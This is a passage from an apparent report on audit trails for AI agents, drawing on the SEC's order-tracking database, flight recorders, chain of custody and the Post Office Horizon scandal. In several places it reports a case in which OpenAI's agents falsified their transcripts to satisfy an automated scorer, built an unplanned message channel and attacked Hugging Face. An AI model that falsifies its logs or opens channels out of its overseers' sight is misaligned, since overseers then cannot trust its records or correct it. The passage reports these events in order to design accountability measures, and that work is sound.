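Rule 613 also requires firms to synchronise their reporting clocks with NIST time. FINRA's version for brokers, in a set of twelve rules filed with the SEC, makes clock synchronisation and time stamps separate duties. Exchanges must stay within 100 microseconds (millionths of a second) of NIST time, as WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say* reported when the plan was new. Brokers have a limit of 50 milliseconds, 500 times looser, and one second for events recorded by hand.

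Two brokers' clocks can therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds while both obey the rule. Computers can accept and fill an order in far less time than that. Birch may comply with the rule and still have a timestamp for sending R2 that is a few hundredths of a second later than the exchange's timestamp for receiving it.

Imprecise clocks hardly matter for following one order, because the route numbers fix the sequence of steps. They matter more when an investigator needs to compare orders that aren't linked. An investigator who suspects front-running, in which a broker trades for itself just ahead of a customer's order, wants to know which of two such orders came first, and the clocks may not show this if the orders were within a tenth of a second of each other. Many people involved in the project told WatersTechnology that regulators had not gone far enough. OpenAI's transcripts lacked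 times for individual actions. Numbered hand-overs would at least have shown which of two linked actions came first.

### What it costs

The 2016 plan forecast that the database would take in 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. It took in 109 trillion events in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024, more than ten times the forecast. Much of the growth came from options. By the SEC staff's count, the median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

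The SEC had estimated that the system would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. After a series of cuts, the 2026 budget came to about $156 million. At 2024 volume, the first 2025 budget works out to roughly $1.60 per million events. That budget excludes what brokers spend on preparing their reports.

Some of the savings came from keeping less data. The operator may now delete data older than three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. An investigator looking into a four-year-old fraud may therefore find that the linked record is gone and have to go back to the brokers. The operator also has more time to link events and less work to do on late reports.

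The exchanges and brokers also fought over who should pay. In July 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the funding scheme that the SEC had approved in 2023. A replacement, approved in March 2026, charges one third of the fees to the exchanges and FINRA, one third to the brokers who execute for buyers, and one third to the brokers who execute for sellers. It bars billing brokers after March 2028. Opponents challenged it in court the same month it was approved.

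### Taking the names out

The original plan required the database to hold customers' names, addresses, dates of birth, social security numbers and account numbers. One security breach would have exposed most people in the country who own shares directly. Opponents also objected that the government could watch investors who were under no suspicion. Plaintiffs in a Texas class action are challenging the SEC's power to order such a system.

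The SEC has gradually reduced the customer data collected by the order-tracking system. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and individuals' account numbers. In February 2025 it dropped the requirement to report names, addresses and birth years for US individuals. In January 2026 it made those exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the deletion of customer details already collected.

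The database still has to recognise the same customer at two different brokers. Each broker transforms the customer's social security number and sends only the result to a separate, isolated system, which transforms it again to produce a customer code. The teacher gets the same code whether she trades through Alder or another broker. The trading database doesn't hold her name, so a regulator who needs it has to ask a broker.

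The arrangement works less well for foreign customers. Someone who gives one broker a passport and another a national identity card may receive two codes, which the SEC concedes can make it harder to see the full extent of that person's trading.

Removing the names protects customers from a thief more than from the government. A stolen copy of the database would now be far less useful for fraud. A regulator with a stated purpose can still follow one code across the market, and needs a single answer from a single broker to attach a name to it. Some privacy critics will find that insufficient. It is a reasonable compromise all the same, and a log of AI agents' work could copy it, with a code for the originating principal that only that person's own company can resolve. (European data law, with its right to erasure, makes holding the names harder still.)

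Ownership of the system is still unsettled. The exchanges that own it also report to it, and FINRA complains that four groups of affiliated exchanges control 21 of the 27 votes. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* (2026), from the brokers' trade association, attributes "significant cost overruns" to this governance. On 20 November 2026, the SEC (2026) proposed to repeal Rule 613, run the database itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Brokers would report substantially the same information as now.

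According to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*, the proposal would replace the current numerical thresholds for reporting errors with written policies for correcting errors, reviewed at least once a year. A firm with a high error rate might then comply if its policy were well written. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days after its official publication. In August, when the SEC was still weighing the idea, Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail* reported that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

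CNA reports that the SEC has cited the system's data in connection with an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. It also notes that the administration has stepped back from the demand in Project 2025, a conservative policy manifesto, to abolish the database outright.

### Messages the archive never received

The SEC has exempted brokers and market makers on exchange floors from reporting their spoken orders and quotes to the CAT until July 2030. Some cost estimates had assumed that each floor participant would hire a full-time employee to write them down. Because the exemption is public, investigators can allow for the gap.

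Rule 17a-4 requires a broker to keep copies of its business communications, and large firms do this by capturing everything on their official email and chat systems. In December 2021 the brokerage arm of JPMorgan admitted that, from at least January 2018 to November 2020, its employees had often discussed business by text message, WhatsApp and personal email. The firm had kept none of these messages. Managing directors took part, including supervisors whose job was to enforce the firm's communications policy. The firm paid $125 million to the SEC and $75 million to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives.

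Sixteen more firms settled with the SEC in September 2022 for a combined $1.1 billion, and by late 2024 the SEC's penalties in this campaign had passed $2 billion.

In these cases, the stored emails were intact and every test of the storage would have passed, but the missing messages had never been archived. In the 2022 cases, investigators could measure the gap once the firms collected messages from the personal phones of a sample of their staff, which could be compared with the archives. JPMorgan had meanwhile been answering subpoenas, often without searching employees' personal phones, and acknowledged that this had deprived SEC staff of timely access to evidence.

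Heavy fines for any gap in a firm's message archive fall on diligent firms as well as careless ones, because no firm can see every phone its employees own and some gap is close to certain. This is a fair objection to the size of the fines, but without some penalty, a broker would gain from an incomplete archive whenever the missing messages were embarrassing.

### Applying this to agents

The route numbers would work almost the same way for agents. The paying agent would number its request to the checking agent, both firms would report that number, and a request with no matching receipt would reveal a gap. The hand-over from the checking agent to its subagent is harder to verify because one firm runs both agents. The same problem arises under Rule 613 when a broker passes an order from one of its desks to another. The broker must report the transfer and identify the desk, but there is no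 independent second report to compare, so compliance depends on the penalty for leaving the transfer out.

The numbers also depend on co-operation. Brokers have to register and all report the same few kinds of event, whereas anyone can run an agent, and agents do far more varied things than buy and sell. OpenAI's agents would not have attached a route number to their attack on Hugging Face. But a shared numbering scheme looks quite practical between businesses that deal with each other willingly, like the two in the invoice example.

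Having an outside party hold the records mainly raises the questions of who pays and who can be trusted with the data, and the CAT's history gives little reason to expect a quick answer to either. At the CAT's cost per event, storing the basic facts of an agent's actions would be very cheap. The full text of the agent's reasoning and tool results would take up much more space and contain far more private material than a share order does.

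Penalties for gaps in records can also work for operators of AI agents, provided someone has a second record that can reveal the gap. AI companies are better placed than the banks were to have one. The transcripts of OpenAI's agents recorded most of what the agents posted on their message board, whereas the banks had not been copying their traders' phones.

Personal liability does not carry over to AI agents. A trader who moves a conversation to WhatsApp risks her job and pay, and an accountant who shreds papers to defeat an inquiry risks prison, but an agent that writes a false entry faces no such penalty. The Sarbanes-Oxley offence is also hard to apply to the people who build or run the agent, because it requires that a person knowingly acted to obstruct an investigation. An engineer whose agent wiped a log on its own initiative had no such aim. Rule 17a-4 is a more useful model because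 a broker violates it when a required record is missing, regardless of intent.

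## Flight recorders

Unlike a broker, which writes and stores its own records, an airliner carries two recorders that run automatically, and an outside investigator takes them after a serious accident. Investigators have still lost recordings they needed because the recorder overwrote them, lost power or, in one disputed case, may have been switched off by a pilot.

### What the recorders store

US regulations, reproduced in OMB.report's *CVR/FDR Data Collection (25hrs/25hrs)*, list what investigators must be able to determine from a flight data recorder's measurements, such as time and altitude. An appendix sets the range, accuracy and recording interval for each item. For airliners built since August 2002, a later rule lists at least 88 items, including the positions of the controls.

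The cockpit voice recorder stores the pilots' conversation, their radio calls and any other sounds the microphone above them picks up. Investigators use background sounds such as engine noise, clicks and stall warnings to work out engine speed or the time of a failure, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026).

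National regulators, not airlines, decide what flight recorders must capture, following minimum standards that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets in Annex 6 to the convention on civil aviation. Annex 6 also requires a check of the recorders' built-in tests before the first flight of the day and regular inspections of the stored data. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the recorder's container needs a bright colour, reflective tape and an underwater beacon that is unlikely to come off in a crash.

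*Cockpit voice recorders* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) requires airlines to run the voice recorder continuously from the checklist before engine start to the final checklist. Pilots cannot edit a recording, but they can stop one in flight by pulling the recorder's circuit breaker, which cuts its power. They need access to breakers in case of an electrical fault, and airlines also tell them to pull the recorder's breaker after an accident so that it does not keep running and erase the evidence.

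### Alaska Airlines flight 1282

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet, soon after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight of the 177 people on board had minor injuries, and the crew landed safely.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), puts the blow-out at 17:12. The aircraft's voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound. The airline's manual told the pilots to pull the recorder's circuit breaker as soon as the aircraft was secure, but they did not, and the surviving sound begins at 18:31, more than an hour after landing. Pulling the breaker by about 19:10 would have saved the sound of the blow-out.

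In this case, the recorder captured the sound and then removed it, leaving the record incomplete. This was a failure of integrity even though nobody had tampered with anything. The loss was at least obvious, because anyone could see when the surviving sound began.

The flight data recorder had worked normally. Investigators also had the memory of the two computers that control cabin pressure, and a second data recorder that the airline used for its own monitoring, though no rule requires one. Boeing's engineers used the second recorder to estimate the loads on the panel over the last nine flights, to help explain how it had stayed in place for so long. None of these sources could replace the cockpit voice recording. The captain and a flight attendant had tried repeatedly to reach each other by interphone, and the investigators could not establish whether anything besides noise had stopped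 them, so they could not tell whether to recommend new equipment, procedures or training.

The more damaging gap was in Boeing's factory records. Four bolts that should have held the panel were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. Workers had opened the panel to reach faulty rivets. Boeing's procedure required them to create a removal record, which would have specified the refitting work and the inspection to follow. Nobody created one, so nobody inspected the panel after it was closed, and none of the staff interviewed said they knew who had opened it. An agent system in which log entries trigger human checks has the same weakness, because an unlogged action would not trigger a check.

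### From two hours to 25

The NTSB had been asking for 25-hour voice recorders since 2018. The request followed an incident in July 2017, when an Air Canada jet lined up with a taxiway at San Francisco instead of the runway and descended to 100 feet before flying over two aircraft. The jet's voice recorder overwrote the audio before airline officials learned how serious the event was.

ICAO and European rules already required 25 hours of cockpit voice recording on large aircraft built from 2021. In 2024, Congress required the same of new US airliners from May 2025 and gave airlines until May 2030 to refit older ones. The FAA's 2026 rule extends the requirement to heavy business jets built from February 2027 and lighter aircraft built from February 2029. An FAA (2026) notice repeated the 2027 date to operators in August.

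A 25-hour recorder costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, but refitting an existing aircraft costs more because the airline has to buy a whole new recorder. The FAA estimated that refitting 23,273 aircraft would cost about $582 million, and left refitting out of its own rule partly for that reason. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, which would cost about $338 million at the same unit price.

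The NTSB lists 22 of its investigations since October 2018 that were hampered because cockpit audio had been overwritten. In three of them, investigators learned of the event late. A recorder must keep its audio for longer than people take to notice that something went wrong, and two hours was often too short even for events as conspicuous as a near-collision on a runway.

### Jeju Air flight 2216

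On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 landed at Muan in South Korea without its landing gear down, skidded off the runway and hit a concrete structure, killing all but two of the 181 people on board. ABC News' *Black boxes from South Korea plane crash failed to record* reported that both recorders had stopped about four minutes before the crash. Recorders with more memory would not have captured those minutes.

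AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* adds that the aircraft stopped broadcasting its position at the same moment the recorders stopped, which points to a loss of electrical power. The Korea Times (2025) cites reports that the aircraft had no backup battery for its voice recorder. Such a battery lasts more than nine minutes, so it could have covered the missing four. South Korea required one only on aircraft introduced from 2018, and this one arrived in 2017. Even a newer aircraft might have lost the flight data, because the rule covered only the voice recorder.

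The flight recorder data was incomplete, and the most important part was missing. Investigators still had the wreckage, the radio recordings and video of the landing, and in January 2025 they reported bird remains in both engines. This evidence can show what hit the aircraft, but it reveals much less about what the pilots decided next, or why.

### SilkAir flight 185

On 19 December 1997, a SilkAir Boeing 737-300 flying from Jakarta to Singapore fell from 35,000 feet into the Musi River in Sumatra, killing all 104 people on board. Flight Safety Foundation's *Official Report Provides No Conclusions About Cause of SilkAir B-737's Fatal Plunge* (2001) summarises the Indonesian investigation, including these times:

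| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 16:05:15 | The voice recorder stops |
| 16:10:26 | The first officer answers a routine radio call |
| 16:11:33 | The flight data recorder stops |
| 16:12:09 | Radar still shows the aircraft at 35,000 feet |
| 16:12:41 | The last radar reading shows it at 19,500 feet |

The manufacturer examined the voice recorder after the crash and found that it worked. Its electrical supply had continued to power other equipment, including the flight data recorder. An overload that tripped the breaker would have left a distinctive sound on the recording, and investigators found none. Tests showed that cockpit noise hides the sound of someone pulling the breaker by hand. A broken wire remained possible, because divers recovered little of the wiring and never found the breaker panels.

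The captain had pulled a voice recorder's breaker before, in June 1997, to preserve a conversation with his first officer about an earlier flight that SilkAir was investigating. He reset the breaker before take-off, but the airline treated the matter as serious and removed him as an instructor.

With no recording of the dive, investigators relied on radar, wreckage and simulators. The flight data recorder had earlier shown a normal cruise setting for the tailplane, but investigators found the mechanism that controls its angle at the furthest nose-down position the pilots' electric switches allow. The *MI185 Final Report* (2001) describes marks on engine parts indicating that both engines were running at high speed on impact. In the simulator, no single control failure reproduced the dive seen on radar, and pilots could recover from each one. A combination of nose-down trim and a rolling input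 did reproduce the dive.

The Indonesian committee concluded that it had no evidence to explain the crash. The NTSB, which had taken part in the investigation, argued that the evidence fitted intentional action, more likely by the captain than the first officer. The Indonesians replied that the facts did not support this. A Singapore police inquiry found no evidence of suicidal intent, according to a judgment of the Singapore High Court (2001).

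The NTSB's account explains more of the evidence about the aircraft. If it is wrong, two recorders that showed no fault must have lost power separately, six minutes apart, just before a dive that no single control failure reproduces. The account is much weaker on which pilot was responsible. The radio call suggests that the first officer was in the cockpit five minutes after the voice recorder stopped. Just before it stopped, the captain had spoken of going back to the cabin, and the investigators could not tell whether he left.

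The record of this flight was also incomplete, and it failed on attribution because nothing recorded who or what had cut the power. The last radar reading came less than seven and a half minutes after the power was cut. A backup battery that took over whenever the supply stopped, even if someone pulled the breaker, would have kept the voice recorder running past that point. Likewise, if an agent's recorder can stop without another system recording when and why, a deliberate stop will look like a fault.

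### Who investigates, and for what purpose

Under Annex 13, ICAO's standard for accident investigation, the investigating authority must be independent, and the only aim of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. States may not release cockpit voice recordings for other purposes unless a designated authority decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to the current investigation or future ones. Courts can therefore obtain the recordings only in some cases.

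In the United States, the NTSB investigates accidents and makes recommendations, while the FAA writes the rules. After an accident, the recorder usually goes to an NTSB laboratory. Federal regulations require the operator to keep the recordings for at least 60 days after a reportable accident that ends the flight. They also bar the FAA from using voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences.

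These limits exist mainly to protect candour. Pilots who fear that their words will be used against them may say less, and a first officer who hesitates to question a captain can be more dangerous than a missing recording. When the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders, 37 commenters raised privacy concerns, including several pilots' unions. Some pointed out that a day's recording would expose pilots to scrutiny over earlier, unrelated flights. One union, the Independent Pilots Association, complained that other countries use recordings in criminal cases, contrary to Annex 13.

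The FAA replied that the investigative benefit outweighed these concerns and that it knew of no case in which it had misused a recording. This doesn't fully answer the unions, because the recorder goes back to its owner after the investigation, and the FAA states that it has no power over what an airline then does with it. The rule binds only the FAA, so it gives little protection to pilots who worry about their employer.

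Critics object that keeping cockpit recordings private shields bad flying. *NTSB Chairman Fails to Understand Why Privacy Relating to Cockpit Voice Recorder* (2000) makes this case in response to the NTSB chairman, who had condemned the broadcast of tape from a 1995 American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia. It argues that privacy for the tapes deters safety, since the Cali recording showed that the crew did not know where they were in mountainous terrain. Bereaved families also have a claim to the best evidence of what happened. But neither point requires broadcasting the tapes, because investigators can publish what a crew did wrong without releasing their voices. Limits on releasing the tapes seem right for individual pilots, provided that the published findings are frank.

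How frank a report is depends on who runs the investigation. NewsX reported that some relatives of the Jeju Air victims questioned the South Korean transport ministry's role in leading the inquiry and asked for independent experts. Indonesia led the SilkAir investigation, and agencies from the United States, Singapore and Australia assisted, according to Singapore's National Library Board (2009). FlightGlobal called the resulting report "evasive and worthless". But the NTSB had taken part in the investigation, and the Indonesians printed its dissent in their final report, so readers could compare the two accounts. Wijk and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI's invitation, had no comparable standing in the Hugging Face case.

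### A black box for robots

In 2017 the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed a similar recorder for robots in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box*. It would continuously store a robot's sensor readings and relevant internal data, so that investigators could establish how and why the robot caused an accident. Winfield and Jirotka argue that without such a record nobody can settle who is responsible, and the public is unlikely to trust the machines.

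In 2020 they and several colleagues outlined a mock accident for investigators to work through, in which a neighbour finds an elderly woman collapsed at home while her care robot, which should have called for help, wanders about. A draft standard for robots that work among people followed in 2022, covering sensor data, movements and control decisions. A staged accident can show whether the stored data are enough to reconstruct events, but it doesn't test the whole regime, because it can't show whether a manufacturer facing a lawsuit would hand the data over.

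### What carries over to agents

A designer can attach a recorder to a robot or an aircraft because each has a single body. A chain of AI agents may grow from three members to several hundred in a day, across firms that have never dealt with each other. Some agent-logging software is already named after flight recorders, but a recorder attached to one agent covers only that agent.

Deciding in advance what to record is also harder for agents than for aircraft. An aircraft has a known set of controls, and engineers can specify how often to measure each one. An agent can call any tool its operator connects, and sometimes, as at OpenAI, it can build a channel that nobody planned. The nearest equivalent to a flight recorder's list of measurements would be Nian and colleagues' list of policy-relevant events, with the time of each.

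US airlines may not operate an airliner without approved recorders. A similar rule would help with growing chains of agents, since an operator could configure its software to refuse to start any subagent without a recorder. This would work inside one firm, but across firms it would need a contract or a regulator. Agents that find another way to recruit help, as OpenAI's did, would escape the rule.

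Agent logs need to be kept longer than flight recordings. Most aviation accidents are obvious at once, but a wrong payment may go unnoticed until the supplier complains weeks later. At OpenAI, container resets erased parts of the agents' transcripts before anyone asked for them, much as the Alaska Airlines recorder erased its recording of the blow-out.

OpenAI's agents falsified their transcripts because they expected an automated scorer to read them. Pilots have a similar worry about their employer listening to cockpit recordings, but they respond by saying less. An AI company could keep one copy of each transcript only for investigators and never use it for scoring or training. Agents would then have less reason to tamper with that copy, if they knew about the arrangement and believed it. This protection should not extend to the company itself. Annex 13 protects cockpit recordings partly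 so that pilots can speak freely, and an operator that withheld its agents' transcripts from an injured customer on the same grounds would be using the rule to protect itself.

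## Chain of custody and the Post Office Horizon convictions

Several people often handle a piece of evidence in a criminal case, so police forces keep a custody log, a list of everyone who has held the item between its seizure and the trial.

### Signing for evidence

Suppose police officers search a flat and seize a phone and some white powder. An officer seals the powder in a numbered bag and starts a log. At each hand-over, the person giving up the bag and the person taking it both sign and write the time:

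| Time | Handed over by | Received by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 18:20 | Officer | Property clerk | Storage |
| Tuesday 09:15 | Property clerk | Courier | Transport to the laboratory |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Courier | Analyst | Testing |
| Friday 16:30 | Analyst | Property clerk | Return to storage |

If only the clerk signed the second entry, the courier could later deny taking the bag, and if only the courier signed it, the clerk could claim to have released the bag at some other time.

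Suppose the third entry is missing. The defence lawyer will ask where the bag was after Tuesday morning, and whether the powder the analyst tested came from the flat. Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, the prosecution needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the prosecution claims. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts*, a 2009 case about drug analysis, the Supreme Court noted that gaps in custody normally affect the weight of the evidence, not its admissibility. So the jury usually sees the test result, hears about the gap, and decides how far to trust the result.

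A judge is more likely to exclude the evidence when nothing else connects it to the scene. Powder looks like other powder, so if the bag vanished for two days and came back with a broken seal or a different weight, perhaps no reasonable jury could say what was in it. The officer can identify the phone by its serial number without any log, but the serial number does not show whether anyone has added messages to the phone since. Entries in an AI agent's log are more like the powder, because a substituted line of text looks just like an original one.

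### What a certificate proves

Until December 2017, a party using data from a phone or server as evidence in a US federal court often had to bring a technician to explain where the data came from. Two additions to Rule 902 now allow a written certificate instead.

Rule 902(13) covers machine-generated records, such as server logs. The text on the U.S. Courts site requires a qualified person to certify that the record came from a process or system that "produces an accurate result". Joseph's *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence* explains that the certificate must give the certifier's qualifications, the testimony they would give at trial and the process that generated the record. The other side must receive the evidence and the certificate in advance.

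Under Rule 902(14), a copy of a phone's memory, for example, qualifies if an examiner hashes both the memory and the copy and the two hashes are identical, according to JD Supra.

These certificates show only that the copy matches the file as it stood on the day of copying. If the checking firm's engineer copied its log after the employee had changed the account number, the two hashes would still match, and the engineer could honestly certify the copy.

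A certificate also does not show that the contents are true or who put them there. The official note to Rule 902(13) states that certification "does not preclude an objection that the information produced is unreliable". The note to Rule 902(14) gives the example of a defendant who can still argue that somebody else put the data on a hard drive.

The phrase "produces an accurate result" comes from an older provision, Rule 901(b)(9). *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the criticism that this wording confuses authentication with reliability. The criticism is fair, because an engineer's truthful certification that a system works well is weak evidence about one disputed entry.

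### The stalled rule on AI evidence

A committee of judges and lawyers has spent three years considering whether AI output needs stricter treatment as evidence. Its main proposal, Rule 707, would apply the reliability test for expert witnesses to a program's conclusion when a party submits it without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes a mixed response to the draft published in August 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said there was already a problem, especially in criminal cases, while a few commenters saw none yet. Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad.

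On 7 May 2026 the committee narrowed the draft to AI and added a duty to notify the other side. The new draft also ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the AI produced its result. The committee then decided not to publish it for comment, and plans to ask technology experts at its autumn meeting whether a rule is needed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026), any version is more than three years from taking effect.

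The draft would cover AI output only where a human giving the same evidence would count as an expert. A log entry recording that the paying agent sent €4,800 at a certain time would presumably stay under the ordinary rules, but the draft might cover the checking agent's conclusion that an account belonged to the supplier. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges assessing such evidence should consider what records the system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An operator with no audit trail could therefore find it harder to use its agent's conclusions in court.

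The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. A party claiming that generative AI had fabricated an item would first have to present evidence of this, and only then would the other side have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic. This is sensible for videos, since otherwise anyone could force a hearing by alleging a fake. It would be much harder on a customer who disputes an AI company's transcript, because the evidence of fabrication would be on the company's machines. Hundreds of British sub-postmasters had a similar problem.

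### The Horizon shortfalls

Sub-postmasters run local post office branches under contract with the Post Office, a state-owned company. From 1999 the Post Office moved its branches to Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. When Horizon showed more cash than there was in the till, the Post Office held the sub-postmaster liable for the difference. Many sub-postmasters were also prosecuted, usually by the Post Office itself.

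According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, a rise from about eight a year to more than fifty. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. Such a jump after the Post Office introduced new accounting software should have raised doubts about the software. It could also have meant that Horizon was exposing thefts the old accounts had missed, and the Post Office acted as if that were the explanation.

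A group of 555 sub-postmasters sued the Post Office. In December 2019 the High Court (2019) found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change and delete data in those accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had denied this for years. The judge, Mr Justice Fraser, said he had "very grave concerns" about the truth of evidence that Fujitsu employees had given in earlier trials, and referred the matter to the Director of Public Prosecutions.

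### Entries under the wrong name

Some false entries in Horizon originated in real transactions. In 2015 the sub-postmistress at Dalmellington in Scotland was transferring £8,000 in cash to an outreach branch. The screen did not move on after she accepted the money, so she pressed Enter again. Horizon recorded the same delivery four times, so her accounts showed £32,000 coming in and she appeared to be £24,000 short. The sending side's record showed only one delivery, so anyone who compared the two records could see the error.

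Horizon generated other entries itself. In October 2012 a customer at the Lepton branch in Yorkshire paid a phone bill of about £76. The connection failed, and Horizon automatically cancelled the payment while recovering. The data available to the Post Office attributed the cancellation to the sub-postmaster, who denied making it. Helen Rose, from the Post Office's security team, asked Fujitsu and learned that the system had generated the entry. Fuller logs showed this, but the standard extracts that the Post Office used in prosecutions did not. In 2013 she warned colleagues that relying on those extracts could mislead a court.

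Fujitsu's support staff made some entries too. When they added a transaction through the central servers, it normally carried a counter number that no real branch used, so a specialist could spot it. Richard Roll, who had worked in the support team, testified that staff sometimes went through the branch's own counter instead. Those entries looked as if somebody in the branch had made them. Fujitsu's log of its most privileged users would not have shown who made an entry, because until 2015 it recorded when they logged on and off but not what they did in between.

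A custody log would have required two signatures whenever support staff accessed a branch's accounts, so the sub-postmaster would at least have known about the access. The same practice would make hand-overs between agents easier to prove, but Horizon also shows that a signature is weak evidence if the signer cannot refuse. Sub-postmasters had to declare their accounts at the end of each trading period to keep trading, and Horizon gave them no way to record a dispute. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office charged her with stealing £36,000. Her own declarations were the evidence of false accounting. An agent receiving a hand-over would need a way to sign for it while recording that it disagreed with the contents.

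Fujitsu protected its audit files with checksums, which work much like hashes, and recomputed them before supplying data for a prosecution. Even if the checksums matched, the entry for the Lepton phone bill would still mislead a court, because the extract didn't show that the software had cancelled the payment. An agent's log can mislead in the same way, for example when the paying agent uses the manager's bank login. The remedy is to record separately whose account was used and what triggered the action (a person, an automatic process or a support engineer), and to include both in any evidence given to a court.

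### The presumption that computers work

Before 2000, English criminal law required a party offering computer evidence to show that the computer had not been used improperly and had been operating properly at all material times (Harris, 2025). Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999, as Horizon was reaching Post Office branches. Computer Weekly has reported that the Post Office supported the change.

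Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, objects that computer scientists do not accept this presumption about software.

The presumption is easy to rebut in theory but hard in practice. The Expert Witness Institute's *Call for evidence* (2025) explains that once a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the party relying on it has to prove that it was. But a sub-postmaster's only evidence was a mismatch between the till and the screen, which theft would also cause. The evidence of malfunction was in Fujitsu's error logs. BCS, the professional body for computing, told the ministry that rebutting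 the presumption is "exceptionally difficult" and that defendants in cases like Horizon had struggled to get those logs.

Seema Misra, who ran the branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's data and got only part of it. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. At about the same time, Post Office and Fujitsu staff were discussing a bug that had produced wrong figures at 62 branches, but nobody told her lawyers. To fix it, they considered having Fujitsu write an entry into each branch's accounts, but warned in their notes that this could raise questions of tampering. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists the bug first.

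The presumption was probably not the main cause of her conviction. The Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it already had a duty to disclose evidence that could help the defence. A different rule on computer evidence would not have made it honest. Many sub-postmasters also pleaded guilty, so no court tested the figures in their cases. But if the Post Office had needed to prove that Horizon worked, it would have had to ask Fujitsu for the error logs before the trial, and somebody other than Fujitsu would have read them.

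### What has happened to the presumption

The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed most of the remaining convictions when it took effect on 24 May 2024. It did not cover convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, and Scotland passed its own law. By the end of September 2026, according to Lloyd, compensation had reached more than £1.7 billion for 14,000 people. The government has announced an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon. Some branches used one such program, Capture, between 1992 and 2000, and a 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll found that it was probably faulty too.

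Reform of the presumption has moved more slowly. The Ministry of Justice ran a call for evidence from January to April 2025. In early 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to abolish the presumption by amending the Victims and Courts Bill. The amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, withdrew it on 10 March, and the presumption stayed in place. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had met the minister and got the impression that she was determined to change the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

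Governments have resisted abolition, arguing that almost all criminal cases involve some computer evidence, so a new burden of proof would slow prosecutions. The amendment largely met that objection, because prosecutors would have had to prove reliability only when someone had reasonable grounds to dispute it. Arbuthnot also cited the minister's own comparison with other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication, yet their criminal courts still function.

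The amendment was weak because it relied on somebody making the challenge. A defendant who can't see the system may not know there is anything to challenge, and defendants who plead guilty don't make a challenge at all. Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how people caught out by a computer error would make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. A right to see the error logs would probably have helped the sub-postmasters more than any change to the burden of proof.

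The ministry also wants any reform to cover only evidence generated by software, including AI, and to exclude evidence that a device captures or records. An agent's log would be hard to classify this way. The agent's explanation of why it chose an account is plainly generated. A list of its payments looks like a recording, but so did the entry showing that the sub-postmaster at Lepton had cancelled a phone bill, which Horizon had generated itself.

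## Certificate Transparency and the cryptography of append-only logs

Fujitsu kept both Horizon's audit files and the checksums that protected them, so sub-postmasters had to trust Fujitsu for both. Since about 1990, cryptographers have designed logs that do not depend on a trustworthy keeper. In an append-only log, the keeper can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones without leaving evidence that an outsider can find. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It also has an unusual way of dealing with events that nobody logged.

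### Chaining the records

Suppose the company and the checking firm in the invoice example had agreed to keep all four records in one log on the checking firm's computers. The simplest protection is a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) ‖ r_i)

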